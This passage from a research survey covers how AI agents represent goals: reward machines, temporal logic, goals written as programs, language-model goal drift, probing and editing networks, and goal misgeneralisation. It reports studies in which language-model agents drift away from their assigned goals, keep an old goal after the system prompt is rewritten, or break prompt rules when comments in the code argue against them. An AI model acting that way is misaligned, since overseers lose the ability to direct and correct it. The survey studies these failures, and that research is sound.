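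The other test gives better evidence of a meaningful goal. A simulated three-joint arm received a higher reward when its view contained more visually striking detail, which happened when its hand was close to an object. The method learned to represent the object's position as the goal and the hand's position as the outcome. A separate learner used these representations to choose movements, and the hand eventually touched the object every time. When the object moved, the goal changed and the arm followed. The method learned its own measure of success, although Rolf and Asada supplied the coordinates of the hand and object, mixed with irrelevant numbers, and fixed the number of goal dimensions at two.

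### How people choose goals

*Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether learning progress also predicts which goals people choose. In an online game, 175 participants chose which of six potions to make and then tried to find the right ingredients in the right order. They made 144 choices and received no external reward for success.

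Ordinary learning progress is a change in performance, so it stays at zero until the first success. But someone trying combinations on a lock makes progress with every combination they rule out. Molinaro and colleagues track this latent progress by the proportion of possible answers still untested:

1 − (sequences tried / possible sequences)

A potion with two ingredients had 12 possible sequences. After three different sequences failed, the value was 0.75, while ordinary learning progress was still 0. Once a participant found the recipe, the value dropped to 0.

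The researchers compared five models of how participants chose potions, scoring each by how well it accounted for individual participants. The scores added up to about 1. A model that combined past performance with latent progress scored 0.63. Adding a preference for potions whose recipes built on one another to that model gave 0.22. A model that combined performance with ordinary learning progress scored 0.12, and one that used performance alone scored close to zero. Participants typically favoured potions they were still failing to make but were close to working out.

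Learning progress therefore predicts people's choices, as long as it includes progress that doesn't yet show in their results. The game suited this measure particularly well, because each potion had a limited number of possible answers and every failure ruled one out. The participants, who were university students, chose from a fixed menu, so the experiment doesn't explain how people invent goals. Eight of them mostly repeated a few potions they could already make, and did much worse when the test required the others.

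### Goals chosen by language models

Measuring progress separately for each goal is impractical when there are thousands of goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to predict progress instead. The model estimates the agent's probability of success at a goal, and this estimate is compared with one from an earlier copy of the model. If the estimate has changed from 0.2 to 0.5, the progress is 0.3. The model learns to give similar goals similar embeddings, so success at growing one plant also raises its estimates for other plants.

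The agent, a small language model, practised in a text world with 25,000 goals, 80% of which were impossible, for example because a scene lacked the water needed to grow a plant. Only 0.1%, or about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind. Within 500,000 episodes, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach at least 90% success on every kind of goal. A method that relied on experts to group the goals learned faster, partly because they had put all the impossible goals in one group.

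MAGELLAN's estimates of success on goals absent from training were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked every goal separately and 0.09 for one that used expert-defined groups. Its estimates were least accurate for goals involving carnivores, where the average error was 0.30. MAGELLAN did poorly when the language model stayed fixed, so the agent's experience had to reshape the goal embeddings. But MAGELLAN only selects goals from a list and doesn't write new ones.

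In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) let language models generate their own goals. They gave a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7 a body on a simulated island with blocks, a rock, a ring and high platforms. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored but gave it no task. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there. The program reset the island and cleared the conversation every hour, but the agents kept their own notes. The agents built towers, tried to climb the highest point, spelled words with blocks and improvised bowling.

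Afterwards, the researchers gave these agents four tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had never seen the island. In an hour, the experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, while the newcomers placed 3.5. Eight of the 13 experienced agents and two of the newcomers built more than two five-block towers. The groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

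The agents' weights never changed, so what they learned must have been stored in their notes. When the researchers edited one agent's notes to remove every mention of how to make extra blocks, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers removed this claim.

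The comparison shows that time on the island helped the agents, but choosing their own goals may not have been the reason, since agents that spent 30 hours on assigned goals or random actions might have learned as much. The agents also had to judge their own success, and at first they sometimes judged it wrongly. One recorded a run of 50 juggling catches, later noticed that the block had never left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

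### Whose goals are they?

One objection is that designers still determine which goals an autotelic agent can set. Forestier and colleagues supplied the goal spaces, and Baranes and Oudeyer supplied the limits and the selection rule. Colas and colleagues note that an externally directed agent often becomes autotelic if its designers move the goal generator inside it. For example, the robot arm trained with hindsight relabelling practised on random targets. If the generator of those targets counted as part of the arm, the arm would set its own goals, but its behaviour would not change.

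*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) studies a language-model agent that sets its own tasks. The paper accepts that an agent's implementation or prompt always constrains its goals, but aims for agents whose behaviour appears unbounded. In their reply, Cloos and colleagues go further, arguing that earlier methods relied on an engineered signal, such as novelty or learning progress, to define what counted as development, whereas their own agents had no reward, list of goals or test of success while they explored. Six of these agents discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump, which the designers didn't know was possible.

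This shows that designers don't have to list an agent's goals or foresee what it will learn by pursuing them. The goals may still have depended on people, since the designers asked for curiosity and prompted the agents to continue whenever they stopped, and ideas such as bowling presumably came from the human writing in the models' training data.

Where a goal comes from is also a separate question from whether the agent represents it. In Forestier and colleagues' loop, the robot uses the goal it has sampled to look up a movement, so replacing that goal would change what the robot does. The island agents stated many of their goals in words, and they took up new goals when the researchers wrote them into the opening message. But the researchers edited only the agents' notes about the island, not the goals the agents had set themselves, so the experiment does not show how far a goal that an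 agent has written down for itself controls what it does next.

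## Goals stated in logic, programs and natural language

The island agents stated many of their goals in sentences, whereas most earlier learning agents received coordinates, images or embeddings. A sentence can express things that a target state can't. Suppose the robot starts in cell 1, the parcel is in cell 4, and the engineer wants the robot to fetch the parcel and return without ever entering cell 5. A target state could show the robot in cell 1 holding the parcel, but a robot that had overshot into cell 5 on the way would end in the same state. "Go to cell 4, then come back" is even harder to convey as a target state, because the robot ends in the same state it started in. An agent whose goal input accepts only one state also can't be given the choice of bringing the parcel to cell 1 or cell 2.

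### Temporal logic and reward machines

Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". F p means that p is true now or at some later step, and G p means that p is true at every step from now on. The engineer's order becomes

F(robot holds parcel ∧ F(robot in cell 1)) ∧ G ¬(robot in cell 5)

In words, the robot will at some point hold the parcel and will then, at that step or later, be in cell 1, and it will never be in cell 5. A program can turn such a formula into an automaton, a device with a limited number of states that changes state according to what it observes. If the attempt ends when the robot returns, four states are enough:

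| State | Meaning | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | Parcel not yet fetched | B on picking up the parcel; Failed on entering cell 5 |
| B | Parcel fetched | Done on entering cell 1; Failed on entering cell 5 |
| Done | Order carried out | None |
| Failed | Robot entered cell 5 | None |

Suppose the robot can sense only which cell it is in. In cell 2 it should step right on the way out and left on the way back, but a policy that receives only "cell 2" gets the same input both times. A policy that also receives the automaton's state can learn to step right for (2, A) and left for (2, B). The automaton's state summarises the part of the robot's history that matters to the goal, much as the robot's previous direction did for the goal of always moving the same way.

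Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use automata of this kind to produce rewards. A labelling function reports which statements P are true after each step. The machine then moves from its state u to a new state u′, and the agent receives a reward that depends on both:

u′ = δᵤ(u, P), reward = δᵣ(u, u′)

In the example, the move from B to Done earns 1 and every other move earns 0. Toro Icarte and Klassen let the agent see the machine as well as the rewards, so it can work out what a step would have earned in another machine state. If the robot steps from cell 2 to cell 1 before fetching the parcel, it earns nothing, but the same step in state B would have earned 1. The robot can therefore start learning the way home before it has ever picked up the parcel. In their experiments, agents that used the machine's structure needed less experience and learned better policies.

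A reward machine can express sequences, loops and conditions, but it can't count indefinitely because it has a finite number of states. It also depends on accurate labels. If a faulty sensor misses the pick-up, the machine stays in state A and the robot keeps looking for a parcel it is already carrying.

A planner can help generate reward machines, so people don't have to write each one by hand. In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues used the Fast Downward planner to find a plan, dropped any ordering of its steps that the goal didn't require, and converted the result into a reward machine. In one test, an agent had to deliver coffee and mail in an office. The machine accepted either order of collection, so the agent could learn which was quicker from its starting point. The agent's upper level chose only among trained options that would advance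 the machine. On new tasks, this agent learned good policies in very few steps and outperformed both ordinary hierarchical learning and an agent that strictly followed one plan.

Other methods train a single policy to follow formulas it was not trained on. According to the 2025 version of *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, giving the network the formula tends to work badly because the right action changes as the task progresses while the formula stays the same. The policy instead receives a list of the conditions still to be met along one successful path through the automaton. At first, the robot's list would be "hold the parcel, avoiding cell 5" and then "reach cell 1, avoiding cell 5". Once it has the parcel, only the second item remains. In the later version of the paper, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) report strong results on new tasks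 in several environments.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) gives the policy only the next subgoal, so it has fewer combinations to learn. But the policy then can't take later subgoals into account. If a robot in cell 3 has to visit cell 2 or cell 4 and then cell 5, the first two options are each one step away, but choosing cell 2 makes the whole trip two steps longer. The method therefore uses a learned value function to choose each subgoal before giving it to the policy.

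### First-order goals

In the automaton, "robot in cell 5" is a single unit. Statements in a first-order language combine predicates with objects, as in STRIPS, so an agent can apply what it learns about one object to others. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) trained networks on such goals in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*. Their network accepts any number of statements about the current state, the available actions and the goal. It uses separate predicates for facts and goals, so "block a is on block b" has one form when it is already true and another when the agent has to make it true.

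The study compares three kinds of hindsight relabelling. Suppose the goal is a tower with block 1 on block 2, block 2 on block 3 and block 3 on block 4.

- *State relabelling* makes everything that is true at the end of the attempt the new goal, including irrelevant facts such as which other blocks are on the table.
- *Propositional relabelling* keeps the largest part of the original goal that the agent achieved. If it got only block 2 onto block 3, that becomes the goal.
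- *Lifted relabelling* replaces the named blocks with variables. If the agent stacked blocks 7, 5 and 9, the attempt counts as a success at building that three-block tower.

Ståhlberg and Geffner trained the networks on small problems and tested them on much larger ones, for example 20 to 50 blocks after training on at most 14. Over 1,500 tests, the networks solved 82.4% with propositional relabelling, 78.6% with lifted relabelling and 51.0% with state relabelling. The classical planner LAMA solved 80.8%. The networks chose one action at a time without backtracking, which LAMA could do, and their solutions were often much shorter than LAMA's. But each type of problem had its own network, selected from ten training runs, whereas LAMA needed no training.

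The first two percentages are close, but the methods fail on different tasks. In a maze, the goal is a single statement about the agent's position, so the agent cannot achieve just part of it. Training with propositional relabelling ran for 120 hours on mazes without a successful attempt. Lifted relabelling can replace the target with the place the agent reached, and networks trained with it learned to solve every test maze. Both methods did badly when a truck that could carry one package at a time had to bring several to the same place. Random exploration almost never delivered two packages, so the networks typically learned to deliver only one.

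Relabelling can also hide dead ends. In a sandwich-making problem, an agent may use up the gluten-free ingredients before it has fed the children who need them. Relabelling records the attempt as a success at feeding the other children, so the network gets no example of what it should have avoided.

### Goals as programs

People often set themselves goals more elaborate than building a tower of blocks. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked participants to invent a single-player game in a simulation of a child's bedroom, and collected 98 games. They translated each game by hand into a program in a language based on the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems. Each program describes what the player should do and how to score it, and may also describe how to set up the room or when the game ends. The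 program takes a record of the player's actions and returns a score. One game, for example, gives a point each time a ball touches a wall and the player then catches or touches it.

In Colas and colleagues' terms, such a program is a goal-achievement function that people can read and take apart. Five structures, such as holding an object, made up almost half of all structure occurrences in the games, while half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. People therefore reused common parts and added unusual ones. They also drew on common sense about objects, stacking blocks and throwing balls but never trying to stack balls.

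Davidson and colleagues then built a model that writes new games. It scores a program g as

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) is a list of 89 features, such as the program's size and whether its parts are related, and θ is a list of learned weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the human games score higher than randomly damaged copies. The model then repeatedly alters programs and keeps the best one of each type, which prevents it from producing thousands of versions of the same game.

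A hundred people rated human-made and generated games without knowing which were which. The ratings showed no clear difference between the human-made games and generated games of the same types on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human-like the game seemed. Generated games of other types were harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. In one, the player had to throw golf balls into a bin but lost four points for each ball that landed there. Raters often disagreed, so the study could have missed small differences between the human-made games and generated games of the same types.

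The results show that programs can describe many playful goals and help generate plausible new ones. They don't show that people store goals as programs, and Davidson and colleagues didn't train an agent to play the generated games. The researchers also note that a goal such as doing well in school doesn't obviously translate into a single program.

### Instructions in natural language

An instruction-following policy takes a sentence as its goal. An encoder turns the sentence into one or more embeddings, and the policy combines these with its observations to choose an action. Before training, the embedding of "go to the parcel" has no connection with parcels. Training creates this connection by rewarding the agent when the outcome fits the sentence, or by having it imitate demonstrations labelled with instructions.

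Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues introduced BabyAI, an early test of instruction following, in 2018. Its agent moves around a grid of rooms called Minigrid and sees only the area in front of it. An instruction might tell it to pick up a grey box, then go to a key and open a door. Geffner points out in *Target Languages (vs. Inductive Biases) for Learning to Act and Plan* that the task resembles classical planning, except that the agent gets no description of its actions or of the goal language. Agents needed millions of trials and still didn't succeed every time.

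Many robot policies now start from a model already trained to link words and images. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was trained on images and text from the web and then also on recordings of a robot carrying out instructions. It receives a camera image and an instruction and outputs arm movements as strings of symbols, just as it outputs words. Later policies such as π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, take the same kinds of input but generate continuous movements. The earlier training helps with objects missing from the robot recordings, since the model may already connect their names with their appearance. As with any goal input, though, the policy may learn to ignore the instruction, for example if every recording with a drawer in view came with the instruction to open it.

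### Goals in a language model's context

A language-model agent usually receives its goal as text. A program calls the model repeatedly. Each time, the model reads its context, which contains the developer's instructions (the system prompt), users' messages, and a record of earlier actions and results, and then writes the next action. An engineer can read the goal in the system prompt and replace it without retraining the model. Training has also given the model dispositions, such as a tendency to protect private data, that may affect its actions even if the context doesn't mention them. These dispositions count as implicit goals, although researchers have begun to decode some goals from models' internal activity.

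Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to a written goal during a long task. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with a system prompt to either maximise profits or minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received news reports and emails arguing for the other goal, but no instruction to switch to it. All four models, which are now old, drifted to some extent. They drifted much less when told that the assigned goal was their only one.

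In a harder version, the agent was instructed to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents tended to keep pursuing profit after it ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 trading quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

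To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single repeated token, keeping the same amount of text between the goal and the later decisions. The agents drifted much less. When the researchers kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. The agents therefore seem to have copied the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

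Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measure drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total budget

so an agent with 80% of its budget in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Under pressure from news and emails, the newer models stayed close to zero for 30 quarters. Some did much worse when they took over after 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Other models appeared to recognise the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively.

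Menon and colleagues also rewrote the goal in the system prompt halfway through a run, which is equivalent to overwriting the number in the target robot's memory. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept to the old goal, whereas Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched. So the written goal is only one influence on the next action, and a long record of actions that served another goal can outweigh it.

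Dispositions from training can also override the prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents rules that conflicted with values such as privacy or security, and put comments in the code that argued for breaking them. The agents generally broke these rules more readily than rules that supported the same values, although one of the three models did the opposite for privacy. Some of these departures might be good judgement, since an agent shouldn't write passwords into code even when a rule tells it to, but they still show that the prompt isn't the only thing guiding the agent.

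An agent can also lose a written goal when a session outgrows the context. The program may replace older text with a summary, and later summarise that summary. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested this with 20 project requirements, each mentioned once in conversation. On average, 91% remained after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three. With the full text in context, the model kept them all. It tended to replace lost requirements with common defaults, such as a newer version of a programming language, so its work still looked reasonable. The remedy in such cases is to store the goal outside the summarised text. Strengthening the agent's commitment to the goal would not help, because the agent no longer has access to it.

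Developers also have agents make plans and check their results against the goal before finishing. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that such a check may reveal drift from the goal only after much wasted work, and trains a second agent to detect and correct it along the way. Gradual drift is hard to detect because each step can look sensible.

Agents have completed longer and longer tasks despite drift. The evaluation organisation METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. A 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues, cited by Menon and colleagues, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models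 are improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

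An agent that completes a long task must have kept track of enough of its goal to finish. But the time horizon doesn't separate this from skill at the task, or show how the agent would respond to a history of pursuing a different goal.

### Language models and planning problems

A planning problem gives a language model an exact goal, and a program can check the answer. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tested language models and classical planners on 360 newly generated problems of eight types, some of which needed plans with hundreds of steps. The models received the actions, starting state and goal in PDDL and had to write a complete plan without other software. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

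In a second round, the researchers replaced every meaningful name, such as "drive" or "truck", with a random string but kept the logical structure the same. This change makes no difference to a classical planner.

| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with obscured names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
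| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |

With normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the strongest planner, Scorpion Maidu. Its advantage came from particular types of problem. For example, it solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making problems, while the planner solved 23. On problems about planetary rovers, it solved 16 and the planner solved 31. All the language models did worse when the names were obscured, so the meaning of the words had been helping them to some extent. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the problem types from their structure alone, so it may have used what it remembered about them. But it never recognised the other four, and it solved only seven fewer of those problems with obscured names than with normal ones, so it can evidently work towards a goal stated in words that have no meaning for it.

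The planners usually needed seconds on one processor core, while the language models used far more computing power. A language model can also write an invalid plan, so Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with separate software.

Alternatively, a language model can write the goal and a planner can do the search. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals for testing video games and other planning problems. Employees of a games-testing company wrote the goals in ordinary English, and most of the goals came from people with no PDDL experience. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available predicates and objects, and the correct answer in those cases was to report this. The six models gave correct answers for 92% to 96% of the goals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate.

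Of the 45 goals that had no correct translation, each model still wrote a formula for two to four. This error is more serious than refusing a goal that could be expressed, because the planner may then carry out the wrong goal. Early prompts produced many more such errors, until Balyo and colleagues added reasons why a goal might be impossible to express. In the corridor, "keep the parcel dry" would still need a predicate for "wet". "Never enter cell 5" could not be expressed directly, because the goals in this test described only the final state. A model would have to reject it, or the designer would have to add a predicate that records whether the robot has ever entered that cell.

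## Goal representations that form inside trained networks

An agent trained only on reward is not given a formula, program or sentence that states its goal. Suppose the corridor robot has a camera, the parcel lies in a different cell in each episode, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. A fixed table with one step per cell will not work, because the right step from cell 3 depends on where the parcel is. A network that learns this task might form an internal signal for the parcel's position and use it to choose each step, or it might link many different image patterns directly to steps. The robot would walk to the parcel either way, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell which it does.

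### Probes and interventions

A neural network turns its input into an action through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information out of them. For the robot, a researcher would record the activations g in many episodes, note the parcel's cell each time, and train one list of weights for each cell. The score for cell k is the weighted sum

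score = wₖ · g

and the probe's answer is the cell with the highest score. If the answers are right in new episodes, the activations contain the parcel's position in a form that a simple model can read.

Decoding the parcel's position with a probe does not show that the network uses it. The camera image already shows the parcel, so the activations may contain traces of its position whatever the network has learned. Researchers therefore compare the probe with one trained on the raw input. A large probe may also compute the position itself. Even if the activations contain the position, the network may not use it, as with the spare 5 in the table robot's memory.

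An intervention tests whether the network uses the information in its activations. The researcher changes some activations while the network is running and watches what the agent does. She can set them to zero, replace them with activations from another episode, or add the probe's weights for a particular cell to them. Suppose the robot is in cell 3 and the parcel is in cell 5. If the robot turns left when she puts in the activations for "parcel in cell 1", the network was using those activations to choose its direction. She should also try random changes of the same size, since any large disturbance might make the robot turn.

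### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments in the early 2020s gave researchers a reason to look for such signals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

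The same thing happened in mazes. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys earned no reward.

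In CoinRun, the cheese maze and the maze with the yellow line, the training reward fitted two goals equally well. In the game with chests, keys earned nothing by themselves, but the agent needed one for every reward. More varied training reduced the problem in CoinRun and the cheese maze. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels reduced it greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) instead tested an agent that kept learning in the new levels without receiving rewards there. This agent turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck.

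Making such an agent more skilful may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans towards the wrong goal, a better model of its environment lets it pursue that goal more competently.

Behaviour alone left the learned goals ambiguous. The CoinRun agent might have been moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end, and it took further experiments to favour the first explanation. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, therefore looked inside one of the maze networks. Its training mazes had the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five block in the top right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, such as the number of steps to the cheese from the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, predicted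 its choice in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, the network's preferred step where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the step changed in 11%. They then raised one of the 32,768 activations, at a position they chose, and the network often walked to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

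Editing all 11 channels gave only partial control over where the network went. Moving the cheese itself redirected the network more reliably, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. It was also hard to steer the network to places far from the route to the top right corner.

It is also unclear whether the edit changed the goal. The channels mark where the cheese is, and the network tends to approach cheese, so raising an activation may work like a false sighting of cheese. The target robot, by contrast, goes to cell 2 because someone has made it the destination, whatever the cell contains. The edit affected behaviour as a new destination would, but the experiment can't show whether it changed the network's destination or only its representation of where the cheese is.

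### Plans inside networks trained on reward

Some networks represent a plan for reaching a goal as well as the goal itself. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays Sokoban well after training on rewards alone, without being given a model of the game. The network runs its layers several times before each move, carries its internal state over to the next move, and solves more levels if it gets extra time to compute at the start of a level.

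In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) suspected that the network used this time to plan. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the player would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which direction the player would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 activations for one square, yet did far better than probes given the game board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

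While the network was computing, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, the predictions became more accurate with the extra computation.

To test whether the network followed these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. Normally the network took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When made in the last layer, these changes caused the player to walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

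Work on a separately trained network of the same type is consistent with this account. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the player sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. Particular channels represent directions, and high activation on a square means a box there will move in that channel's direction. Suppose a box in cell 2 of the corridor has to reach a target in cell 5. The finished plan is high activation in the "right" channel at cells 2, 3 and 4. One set of weights spreads activation forwards from cell 2, and another spreads it backwards from cell 4, next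 to the target. An obstacle produces negative activation, which travels back along the path and erases its last steps, so another route can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

Erasing what these 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Direct edits to the channels changed the player's own movement in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on probes. The probes predicted the player's moves well but did not isolate what caused them, because they gave some weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

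Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that training on rewards produced a network that itself searches for good actions. Its internal scoring also differs from the reward it was trained on. Each step reduced the player's reward by 0.1, but the activations don't record how long a path is. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect box and target sooner.

A plan differs from a goal, however. Part of the goal is readable, because some channels mark the target squares where the backward search starts, but the rule that boxes belong on targets is built into the weights. The edits in these studies changed routes and single moves. They don't show that anyone could give the network a different aim, such as pushing boxes into corners.

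The evidence is weaker for a more lifelike task. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in an arena of 96 by 96 squares while seeing only the 9 by 11 squares around them. The agents had to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. They explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. They favoured places they had visited recently and places where they had seen more cows, and avoided those where they had met more predators. A probe could use an agent's current activations to estimate its position 50 to 100 steps into the past or future better than chance.

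But these agents were trained to predict their own position as well as to earn reward. Without the prediction objective, the probe did no better than chance, so the reward alone had not produced a readable record of position. A future position can also be predictable without being a destination the agent selected, as when an agent habitually circles back to its starting point. The behaviour does suggest memory and choice between places, but the probe results alone don't establish that the agents planned their routes.

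### A stated goal inside a language model

A language-model agent receives its goal in the prompt, but we can't tell from the prompt how the model represents that goal while choosing an action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a grid with walls. The model had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time.

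The researchers first compared the model's steps with the best possible ones. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong steps went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its tendency to seek keys came from training rather than the prompt, and would be a milder form of the drift from stated goals in longer tasks.

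They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. A probe with an extra layer identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On 11 by 11 grids, it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a probe that only computed a weighted sum of the activations. The decoded maps were blurred and often marked several squares near the true goal as the goal. Even on the largest grids, though, the square rated most likely to be the goal averaged less than two steps from the true one.

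Before each step, the model writes out some reasoning. The probes gave different results before and after it:

| What the probe estimates | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | wrong by 3.2 steps on average | wrong by 2.7 steps on average |
| Next action | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

Longer plans were slightly easier to decode before the reasoning than after it. The probe predicted all of the first five actions correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Reasoning therefore seems to replace a rough representation of the whole grid with information about the next step.

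A decoded map could help explain a model's mistakes. If a wrong step would be right on the decoded map, the model may be pursuing the goal with an inaccurate representation of where things are. On average, 57.9% of the wrong steps were of this kind, though some would match an inaccurate map by chance. Steps that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid, so the model evidently had information that the probe missed.

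The interventions didn't settle how the model uses this information. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a version of the grid in which the goal or the agent was elsewhere, and inserted them into one layer at a time. In 456 attempts across three layers, the model never changed its action. The action did change when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to giving it a different grid, so this result provides little evidence about where the goal is represented. The probes show that information about the goal is present, and the model clearly acts on the goal, but Arghal and colleagues didn't find a part they could edit to redirect it.

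### What a capable agent must know about its world

Probes examine one network at a time. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of any agent that is good enough at enough goals contain a model of its environment, however the agent works inside, and that a procedure can recover this model. The paper defines a world model as the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that others also use the term for video generators and learned simulators.

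The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. It sees the whole state and always chooses the same action for the same history and goal. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the agent's chance must be at least 0.72.

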